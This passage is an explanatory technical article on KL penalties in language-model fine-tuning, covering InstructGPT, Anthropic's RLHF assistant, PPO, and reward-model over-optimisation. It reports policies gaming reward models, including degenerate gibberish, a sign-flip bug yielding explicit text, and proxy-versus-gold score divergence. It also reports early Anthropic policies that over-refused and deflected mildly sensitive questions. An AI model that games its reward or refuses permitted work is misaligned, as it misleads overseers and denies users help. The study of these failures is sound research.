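# How InstructGPT, Anthropic's RLHF, DPO, SimPO, GRPO and DAPO use KL regularisation

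## What does a KL penalty do, and what has to be chosen?

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict a large body of writing, then usually fine-tune it on example responses, and later train it to produce responses that score well, either with people or on a check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. If this last stage pushes too hard for a high score, the model may start producing repetitive or garbled text that happens to score well, or lose abilities it had before. Many training methods therefore penalise the model when its probabilities move away from those of an earlier version. They usually measure this change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions, so the practice is called KL regularisation.

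The use of KL regularisation varies widely across six methods from 2022 to 2025, from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which subtracts an explicit KL penalty from the reward, to DAPO, which has no penalty. InstructGPT and the assistant that Anthropic trained in the same year both learned from human comparisons of responses through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) use the same kind of comparisons without reinforcement learning. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and DAPO, which builds on it, are used mainly to train models that reason about mathematics.

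### The training loop and the distance

The reinforcement-learning methods share a loop. The model writes a response to each prompt in a batch, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A scoring step then gives each finished response a number, the reward. An update changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the loop starts again with the updated model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran this loop on summaries of Reddit posts. They scored each summary once, at its end, with a reward model, a second network they had trained to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer.

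The model under training is the policy. The earlier model from which the penalty measures distance is the reference policy; for Stiennon and colleagues it was the model they had fine-tuned on human-written summaries. For a fixed prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the policy produces the whole response y, and π_ref(y) for the reference policy's probability of the same response. The divergence that RLHF uses is

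KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio, log [π(y) / π_ref(y)], over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

Because the samples come from the policy, this is the reverse KL. The forward KL averages log [π_ref(y) / π(y)] over responses sampled from the reference policy. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reverse KL is large when the policy puts substantial probability on responses that are rare under the reference policy. It penalises a policy less for ceasing to produce some of the reference policy's responses, whereas forward KL grows without limit as the probability of any such response goes to zero. Reverse KL is also more practical because the training loop has already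 sampled from the policy.

Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because it runs over every possible response and the set of strings is infinite, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. Even when the length is fixed, there are too many responses to sum over. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to write 24-token continuations, of which there are more than 10^112.

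The log-ratio of one sampled response, by contrast, is cheap. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t)],

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for everything before it. One pass of each model over the text yields every term. A method can therefore add the terms up for the whole response or handle them token by token.

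Averaging the log-ratio over sampled responses gives an estimate of the reverse KL, which Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, calls k1. It is unbiased (right on average) but noisy. For two normal distributions 0.005 nats apart, Schulman found a standard deviation 20 times the true value, so reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true KL would take about 40,000 samples. Single estimates can also be negative, although KL never is. Schulman's alternatives, k2 and k3, are never negative. Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by summing over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled response, which is feasible, so only the preceding tokens are random. They prove that this estimator's variance is never higher than k1's.

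### The objective and its optimum

With the distance defined, the objective is short: maximise the expected reward minus β times the reverse KL,

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r(y) is the reward, E_π is the average over the policy's responses, and β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of distance in units of reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from this same objective, and its best solution has a closed form. Multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescale so that the total is 1:

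π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

To see that this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log [π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Put that into J and the reference probabilities cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt).

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so J is largest when the policy equals π_opt. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert calls π_opt the "reward-tilted reference". The formula gives the policy that training should produce, but computing it directly would take too much computation because Z is again a sum over all responses, so training uses the sampling loop instead.

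To see the effect of β, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third earns a reward of 1.

| | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.372 | 0.0001 |
| Answer 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.223 | 0.0001 |
| Answer 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.405 | 0.9998 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | | 0 | 0.11 | 1.61 |
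| Forward KL (nats) | | 0 | 0.10 | 6.39 |

Moving all the probability to the third answer raises the expected reward by 0.8 and gives a reverse KL of log 5, or 1.61 nats. At β = 1 the penalty is twice the gain, so the optimum moves only part of the probability. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.16, and the policy puts nearly all its probability on the third answer. Answers 1 and 2 keep their ratio of five to three in both cases, because the penalised objective changes the ratio between two answers only when their rewards differ. The forward KL is four times the reverse at β = 0.1 because the policy gives almost no probability to two answers that the reference policy gave 80% of the time. At the β = 1 optimum, the log-ratio is +0.70 for the third answer and −0.30 for the other two, so k1 gives a negative estimate on about six samples in ten, although the KL itself can't be negative.

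*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the closed form as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the optimum is the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, which fits a manageable distribution to a posterior that is too hard to compute. The second expression for J above describes this fit.

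They use this reading to argue that the penalty is essential. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every response. They cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks. They also point to Generative Distributional Control, which gets comparable results by minimising a divergence without reinforcement learning, and conclude that RLHF succeeds because of the divergence rather than the reward maximisation.

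The equivalence is exact, but that conclusion seems to me too strong as a general rule.

 

The collapse result describes the optimum, which a finite training run may not reach. When many responses tie for the highest reward, as when a check accepts every correct solution, the policy can also spread probability among them and still maximise the unpenalised objective. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on settings such as β.

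### What the term is for

Researchers have given more practical reasons for the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they had asked people to judge only style. They also wanted to keep the policy in the range where the reward model was valid, since a reward model trained on one kind of text may misjudge another. Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration and helps keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response. A more recent reason is to limit forgetting. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of performance on earlier tasks closely tracked the KL divergence between the initial and the trained model (R² = 0.96).

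Two of these reasons follow from the algebra. The negative of the reverse KL splits into

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E_π[log π_ref(y)],

where H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The first part rewards variety. The second rewards text that the reference policy finds probable, which for a competent reference policy mostly means coherent text. The claim about the reward model is empirical, since a response can be probable under the reference policy and still receive a mistaken score. The forgetting result concerns drift itself, measured as a forward KL, and leaves open whether a penalty is the best way to limit it.

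### Distance from the old policy is a different constraint

InstructGPT and many other RLHF systems update the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which has its own limit on how far the policy moves. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) designed PPO to take several gradient steps on each batch of samples. The snapshot of the policy that generated the batch is called the old policy. For each action (here, each token), PPO estimates an advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than a baseline expectation. It then multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under the old policy. Maximising this product without a constraint leads to destructively large updates.

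Clipping limits the incentive to change the policy. With a clip range of 0.2, raising the ratio of a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain above 1.2, and lowering the ratio of a token with a negative advantage brings none below 0.8. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 with no limit.

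Clipping limits how fast the policy changes but not how far, because the old policy is updated during training. In the three-answer case, if each round of sampling and updating multiplies the third answer's probability by 1.2, which is within the clip range, nine rounds are enough to take it from 0.2 to 1. A KL penalty limits the total change because the reference policy usually stays fixed. With β = 1, the optimal probability is 0.405 regardless of the number of rounds.

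The term "KL penalty" can be confusing because Schulman and colleagues also used it for an alternative to clipping that penalises distance from the old policy. At its best setting, this penalty scored 0.74 on the same robotics tasks. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) also uses the old policy as the anchor in PPO's penalised objective. The distinction matters in practice because, according to Lambert, recent recipes for training tool-using models often drop the penalty against the reference policy and focus on drift from the policy that generated the samples.

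### Four choices

Keeping a model near a reference policy requires choosing where to apply the KL term, how to estimate it, which model to use as the reference and how much weight to give the term.

A method must choose where the KL penalty enters training. It can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, as a constant with no gradient flowing through it, or add the estimate to the training loss as a separate term and differentiate it directly. DPO instead builds the reference policy into a loss on pairs of responses.

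The choice of estimator, k1 or an alternative, interacts with where the penalty is placed. Amini and colleagues stress that training needs the gradient of the KL divergence as well as its value, and a formula that estimates the value well can still give the wrong gradient.

The reference policy is usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which training starts. Lambert mentions that it could also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. A method can also replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy during training, which lets the policy move further from the starting model overall.

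The coefficient β can be constant or adjusted during training. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore set a target KL and used a controller that raised β when the KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2% per step. Lambert notes that modern practice has returned to a small constant β or to none. Values of β from different methods are not directly comparable, because the optimum depends only on r(y)/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect on it as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference policy's samples, whereas a check on a mathematical answer might give a reward of 1 or 0, so the same β has a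 different effect in each case.

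## Why did InstructGPT subtract the penalty from the reward?

OpenAI made the InstructGPT models by fine-tuning GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, to follow written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) subtracted a KL penalty from the reward at every token to limit over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. That aim explains why there was a penalty, but not why it was in the reward. Its place there goes back to earlier work on chatbots, where the training algorithm offered no other obvious place for it.

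### The penalty began in Q-learning

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques et al., 2017) fine-tuned a pretrained sequence model with rewards based on music theory, and used a KL term to keep it close to the pretrained version. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques et al., 2019) applied the method to chatbots. It describes the aim of the earlier work as better transfer from training on data to training on rewards.

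The team had collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies from conversations with more than 40 dialogue models. They wanted to train a new policy on this fixed batch, with no new conversations during training. Most of the rewards came from the user's reaction, such as positive sentiment, a longer conversation or laughter. They used Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the total future reward of each possible next word (here out of 20,000) and the policy favours words with high predictions. Most words never occur in most contexts, so many of these predictions are little better than guesses. Q-learning uses the highest prediction, which is often an overestimate, and there are no new conversations to correct it.

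A policy of this kind has no training loss of its own, because it follows from the predicted rewards. Anything that should keep it near the pretrained model therefore has to enter through the reward. Jaques and colleagues maximised

E_π[r] / c − KL(π ‖ p),

where p is the pretrained dialogue model and c plays the part of β, since a larger c shrinks the reward relative to the penalty. Because the log-ratio adds up word by word, they could rewrite the objective as a reward for each word:

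r/c + log p(word) − log π(word).

Each of the two added terms has its own justification. The log p term favours words that the batch is likely to contain, and the −log π term counters the tendency of dialogue models to give only a few stock replies.

Without the penalty, the policy asked a question in every turn, which one part of the reward directly encouraged, and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, in phrases such as "where did you say to me?". People who chatted with it gave it an average total of 11.9 on five seven-point scales, compared with 14.0 for the same algorithm with the penalty. Compared with the pretrained model, the models that Jaques and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning drew more of the rewarded reactions from users but did not get better quality ratings, so the penalty mostly prevented damage in this experiment.

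### Ziegler's modified reward

Ziegler and colleagues carried the term over to PPO. Its fresh samples remove most of the problem with a fixed batch, but a learned reward model brings back something similar, because a policy trained to maximise its scores will find the text that it misjudges. They trained on the modified reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where x is the prompt and y the response. The reference policy was the model from which reinforcement learning started. For summaries this was usually GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter model that had learned from web pages, and for continuing passages of fiction it was GPT-2 after further training on a collection of books. In both cases they first sharpened its probabilities by sampling at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens likelier still, and the penalty measured distance from this sharpened version.

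Besides keeping the text coherent and the reward model's scores valid, they wanted the term to act as an entropy bonus.

One of their experiments helps separate these purposes. They removed the penalty and, in place of human judgment, used a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to score how positive a continuation sounded. The policy produced the same string for three unrelated passages of fiction, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly". When they replaced the penalty with a plain entropy bonus, with a target of 30 nats, the output became more varied but was still gibberish. Both policies averaged about +8.0 on the classifier's log-odds scale, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text is positive.

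Since entropy alone did not help, the text in the penalised runs must have stayed readable because of the other part of the penalty, which favours text with high probability under the reference policy. The samples come from policies trained on an artificial reward, and a reward model trained on human comparisons might be harder to exploit. Even so, the samples show that the penalty is useful for more than encouraging variety.

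The KL penalty keeps text close to what the reference policy might write, but it does not by itself prevent offensive text, which the reference policy can write fluently. In one accident, a code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Flipping only the reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but with both flipped, the policy kept writing natural language while seeking the lowest human ratings. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy soon wrote only those, even when the prompt was innocent.

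### Fixing the distance instead of the price

For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues kept β constant, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the continuation tasks they fixed the distance and let β vary, with a target of 10 nats when people rewarded positive sentiment and 6 nats when they rewarded vivid description. The controller computes

e = clip((KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2),
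β_new = β (1 + 0.1 e).

With a target of 10 nats and a measured KL of 11, the relative error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the relative error is 0.5, which is clipped to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At this maximum rate, β takes about 35 updates to double, so one noisy KL estimate can't change the penalty much. A target also makes the scale of the reward less important, because if all rewards doubled, the controller would eventually double β too.

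They also used the classifier task to check how close PPO came to the theoretical optimum. They estimated the best possible reward at each KL by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training episodes, the length of their main runs, the trained policies earned much less than this reward at the same KL, but more training largely closed the gap. So a run of ordinary length may not reach the best trade-off for its β, and two runs with the same β can differ because one trained for longer.

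### The summarisation model as reference

Stiennon and colleagues kept the formula. Their reference policy already wrote coherent summaries, and people now compared summaries on overall quality, so the penalty no longer had to make up for qualities they had not judged. Its remaining purposes were to encourage exploration and to keep the policy's output close to the text the reward model was trained on.

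They also tested how far the reward model could be trusted by training policies against an early version of it with a range of β. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened further, people's preferences fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions. Ouyang and colleagues later gave this over-optimisation as their reason for the penalty.

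### The reward for each token

Ouyang and colleagues applied the design to almost any instruction that a customer might send. They computed the penalty "in the same way as Stiennon et al." and set β to 0.02. After the policy has written a response, the reward model, a network of 6 billion parameters, scores it once. One pass of the frozen reference model over the same text gives its probability for each token. Every token then receives

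−β log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)],

and the last token also receives the reward model's score.

Suppose a response has three tokens, with log-ratios of 0.5, −0.1 and 1.0, and the reward model gives it 1.2.

| Token | Log-ratio | Penalty term | Score | Reward | This reward plus all later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.010 | | −0.010 | 1.172 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.002 | | 0.002 | 1.182 |
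| 3 | 1.0 | −0.020 | 1.2 | 1.180 | 1.180 |

Token 2 gets a small bonus because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference policy does, and the bonus pushes that probability back up. Tokens 1 and 3 get a penalty because the policy gives them higher probabilities than the reference policy does. The token rewards add up to 1.172, which equals the score minus β times the log-ratio of the whole response, 1.2 − 0.02 × 1.4. The match is exact because Ouyang and colleagues did not discount later rewards.

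PPO uses these rewards to compute an advantage for each token. A second network, the value function, predicts the figure in the last column from the text so far, and the advantage is roughly the actual figure minus the prediction. InstructGPT's generalised advantage estimate blends this difference with shorter-range ones. If the value function predicted 1.1 at every position, the advantages would be 0.072, 0.082 and 0.080. The update would make all three tokens more probable, but push slightly less strongly on token 1. At this β the penalty is small, about 2% of the score in this example.

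The log-ratios enter this calculation only as constants inside the advantage, so PPO's clipping limits the penalty's effect within one update just as it limits the effect of the score.

Subtracting the penalty from the reward means that PPO needs no new term in its loss, since it accepts any reward. It also means that later penalties count against earlier tokens, so the total for token 1 includes the 0.02 penalty from token 3. If an early word leads the response into text that the reference policy would hardly ever write, the penalties on that text count against the early word too. When the plain log-ratio (k1) is the estimate, this method also gives the correct gradient of the KL on average. The proof is in the discussion of GRPO's loss.

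### Two supervised models

InstructGPT's reference policy was a GPT-3 model that Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned on their demonstrations for two passes, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The paper's formula labels this model "SFT", for supervised fine-tuning, but it is separate from the SFT baselines in the paper's comparisons, which went through the demonstrations 16 times. The reference policy was also the initial policy for reinforcement learning, so every log-ratio was zero when that training began.

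InstructGPT chose the mixture after comparing one and two passes with 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining data. Only the 10% setting stood out in human ratings, though the paper reports that performance did not seem very sensitive to the choice. Anyone who reproduces the method with the 16-pass baseline as the reference measures distance from a different model than InstructGPT did.

### A stronger penalty did not prevent forgetting

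In early experiments, reinforcement learning made the models worse at several standard tests, among them SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, which ask questions about a passage of text. Ouyang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to raise β. The other was to keep training on ordinary text at the same time, which adds a term to the objective:

E[r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] + γ E_pretraining[log π(text)].

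In the InstructGPT paper, "InstructGPT" means this version, called PPO-ptx, unless stated otherwise. Increasing the average log-probability of pretraining text is equivalent to reducing a forward KL from the distribution of that text to the policy. PPO-ptx therefore constrains the policy with two KL terms, one on the policy's own responses to customers' prompts and the other on text from the pretraining data.

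The InstructGPT paper tested the first remedy, a larger β, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with γ at zero and pretrained GPT as the reference policy. Even at β = 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, the scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply. Results were similar with the usual reference policy. With the second remedy, a γ of 20 or more restored the scores on the same model, and the paper used 27.8 for all model sizes.

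The final scores of the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters, are more mixed. These are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt contains worked examples in the few-shot tests and none in the zero-shot tests.

| | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | PPO without pretraining text | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
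| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

Adding pretraining text recovered most of the lost few-shot performance. On zero-shot DROP, it recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost, and the SFT baseline had already lost nearly 12 points before any reinforcement learning. Similarly, for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it raised the few-shot SQuAD score from 48.1 to 58.3, close to GPT-3's 58.9, but the zero-shot score stayed at about 45, compared with 52 for GPT-3.

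A penalty a hundred times stronger failed to preserve the pretrained model's abilities, even when it pulled towards that model. The most likely explanation is that training computes the log-ratio only on customers' prompts and the policy's own responses to them. Closed question answering, the category closest to SQuAD and DROP, made up 2.6% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues classified. A policy can match the reference closely on the other 97% and still change its behaviour on reading-comprehension questions, because the same parameters produce its responses to both. Ouyang and colleagues draw the related conclusion that the pretraining data distribution is critical for keeping the pretrained model's abilities.

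The comparison does not isolate this cause, however. PPO-ptx differs from a larger β in the text it covers, in the direction of the KL, and in the amount of extra training, since it used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode. A reverse KL penalty computed on pretraining text would have been a cleaner test. The sweep of β also covers only the smallest model. The sweep still shows that a KL penalty on the training prompts does not reliably prevent forgetting elsewhere, even though drift and forgetting may rise together across runs, as in the experiments Lambert reports.

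PPO-ptx also has drawbacks. It doubled the training time, and when the researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as many episodes, its scores on both tests fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

### How strong the penalty should be

The KL penalty was still necessary when pretraining text was mixed into training. Ouyang and colleagues varied β in this setup and asked people to rate the responses. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. The result at zero supports their view that the reward model needs protection from over-optimisation, although a low rating alone does not show whether the responses were incoherent or merely exploited the reward model's errors.

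The effect of these β values depends on the scale of the reward. Differences in the reward model's score are the log-odds that a person will prefer one response to another, so a response that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. At β = 0.02, a one-point gain offsets the penalty for 50 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy. At β = 2, it offsets only half a nat, which leaves the policy little room to improve on the model it started from.

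With a coefficient of 0.02, the theoretical optimum is far from the reference policy. At that optimum, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. InstructGPT trained for 256,000 episodes, which is too few to reach it. How far the model moved must therefore have depended on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on β, and the best value in this sweep may not carry over to a longer run or a different reward model. Anthropic chose a much smaller coefficient for its assistant in the same year.

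## Why did Anthropic use so small a penalty, and does a penalty stop over-optimisation?

Anthropic's assistant learned from the same kind of penalised reward as InstructGPT, with a coefficient one-twentieth as large. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximised

r_total = r_PM − β KL(π ‖ π_0),

where r_PM is the score from a preference model (their name for a reward model) and π_0 is the initial policy. They settled on β = 0.001 after trying a range of training settings. They expected the term to have very little effect during most of training, because the KL was typically below 100 nats, and added that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

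The initial policy came from context distillation rather than human demonstrations. Bai and colleagues put a prompt that elicits helpful, honest and harmless behaviour before a large sample of text and recorded a pretrained model's predictions for that text. They then fine-tuned models to make the same predictions without the prompt. The reference policy therefore behaves roughly like a pretrained model that has just read the prompt.

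### What 0.001 costs

At a KL of 100 nats, a coefficient of 0.001 subtracts 0.1 from the reward, while InstructGPT's 0.02 would subtract 2. Anthropic's scores, like InstructGPT's, are log-odds of human preference. A response therefore has to be preferred to the reference policy's response in only 52% of comparisons to offset a penalty of 0.1, but in 88% to offset a penalty of 2.

The two coefficients are still not directly comparable, because the scale of the reward depends on the labellers and the responses they compared. Suppose one group of labellers prefers the better of two summaries 73% of the time and a more consistent group prefers it 88% of the time. The first group's reward model should score the summaries one point apart and the second's two points apart, so the second needs twice the β for the same trade-off between reward and KL. Reward models can also be overconfident, and Bai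 and colleagues found that theirs was less well calibrated at high scores. KL varies too, since longer responses can accumulate more of it.

The two penalties would have been equally strong, though, only if InstructGPT's scores were spread twenty times as widely as Anthropic's for the same differences in quality. That seems unlikely because both scales are log-odds, so Anthropic's penalty was probably much weaker. The KL probably stayed below 100 nats because of the low learning rate (1% of the pretraining rate), PPO's clipping at 0.2, and the length of the runs. The penalty can't have been what limited it because, as with InstructGPT, the theoretical optimum is much too far away for a run of ordinary length to reach.

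### Reward rises with the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues used KL more as a measurement than as a penalty. When they plotted the preference model's score against the square root of the KL from the initial policy, they got roughly straight lines for much of training. Models of different sizes gave roughly parallel lines when they were trained with the same preference model.

Their explanation starts from a small change to the policy. Write the new probability of each response as π_0(y) + δ(y), where the changes δ(y) add up to zero. Expanding the logarithm in the KL divergence, the first-order terms cancel and leave

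KL ≈ ½ Σ_y δ(y)² / π_0(y), while the change in reward is Σ_y δ(y) r(y).

Doubling every δ(y) doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the KL, so the gain is proportional to √KL. This assumes that the initial policy is not already at a maximum of the reward, which is safe to assume before reinforcement learning begins. Bai and colleagues concluded that the policy stays close to the initial one for most of RLHF training.

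The straight line is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. If rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy gains exactly σ√(2 KL) at any distance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that no policy can gain more than this in a model with normally distributed rewards. A straight line could therefore come from the shape of the reward distribution, even at tens of nats, where the probabilities of whole responses have changed greatly.

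Bai and colleagues also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward at each KL. This is true when rewards are normally distributed, but not in general. In the earlier example with three answers, σ is 0.4 and the optimum at β = 0.1 has a KL of 1.61 nats. The formula predicts a gain of 0.72, but the actual gain is 0.80.

They also suggested practical uses for the relation. If the lines for different model sizes are parallel, a developer could train a small model and use its slope to predict how a larger one will perform. They conjectured that a departure from the line might mark the point where training stops concentrating the model on things it already does and starts teaching it something new.

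### Testing one preference model with another

To check for over-optimisation, Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They trained policies against one (the train model) and scored the results with the other (the test model).

The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model gave higher scores than the test model, so some of the apparent progress came from errors specific to the train model. Bai and colleagues repeated the test with preference models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were more robust. They acknowledge that the method can miss errors, because two models trained on similar data may share them. The real over-optimisation could therefore be larger than the gap between the scores.

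Earlier in the project, over-optimisation had led many of Anthropic's chatbot policies to give the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed slight displeasure. Refusing or deflecting is easy to learn and scores well for harmlessness, so the policies had gone too far on harmlessness while they could still improve on helpfulness. Anthropic partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, whereas a stronger KL penalty would have limited optimisation for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

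The team dealt with over-optimisation mainly by collecting fresh data. About once a week, they had crowdworkers compare responses from the latest policies, added the results to the dataset, and trained new preference models and new policies. The new comparisons covered the high-scoring responses on which the old preference models were least reliable. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistants. Anthropic's preference models were larger and regularly retrained, so it needed a penalty less than InstructGPT, which relied on a single reward model of 6 billion parameters. However, Bai and colleagues do not give this as their reason for using a small penalty.

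Anthropic's next method, *Constitutional AI* (2022), replaced human labels for harm with feedback from a model that follows a short list of written principles. The paper lists four motivations, including less evasive answers and faster iteration, and none concerns the KL term.

### A penalty works like early stopping

Lambert calls the KL penalty the most popular tool against over-optimisation, and notes that most RLHF implementations still use one in 2026. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the most direct test of whether it works. Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced human judgment with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used 90% of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters,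 then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' responses.

As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, measured from the initial policy, this curve fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d (a − b log d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy (Gao and colleagues write α and β, but their β is not a KL coefficient). The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(a/b − 1), and its value there is b times d. It falls back to its starting value at e times that distance, which is 7.4 times the KL at the peak. As the proxy model grew, a stayed nearly constant and b fell, so the peak came later and was higher. A larger policy peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller one.

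Gao and colleagues trained most of their policies with no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, they varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, the policy had the same gold score whatever the coefficient. A stronger penalty only made the run settle at a smaller KL, an effect they compare to stopping training early.

At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it widened the gap between the two without any real improvement. This is why the other experiments did not use a penalty.

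So a penalty can prevent over-optimisation by halting the policy before the gold score falls. In this experiment, however, it did not produce a better policy than an unpenalised run reached at the same KL. This is consistent with InstructGPT's poor ratings at β = 0, because an unpenalised run of fixed length may go past the gold score's peak. Setting β therefore poses the same problem as deciding when to stop training, since both require knowing roughly where the peak is. The penalty is convenient because the policy can stay near its stopping point while training continues.

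The result comes from one proxy size and one policy size, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's clipping also slowed the growth of KL in every run, including those without a penalty. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top choice among ten responses was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Its top choice among 30,000 was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55.

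That example used best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without training the policy. Best-of-n reaches a given gold score at a much smaller KL than reinforcement learning does. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the KL without affecting either score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

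### When a small KL allows a large error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) took this last possibility to its extreme in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. The outcome depends on how often the reference policy produces responses for which X is extreme.

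A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose a new policy copies the reference policy almost always, but with probability 10/t it produces a response whose reward is above t. This raises the average reward by about 10 or more, whatever the value of t. The cost in KL is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of how much that probability has grown:

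| Threshold t | New probability of a reward above t | KL if the old probability was t^−3 (heavy tail) | KL if it was e^−t (exponential tail) | KL for a standard normal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | about 5,000 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats | about 5 million nats |

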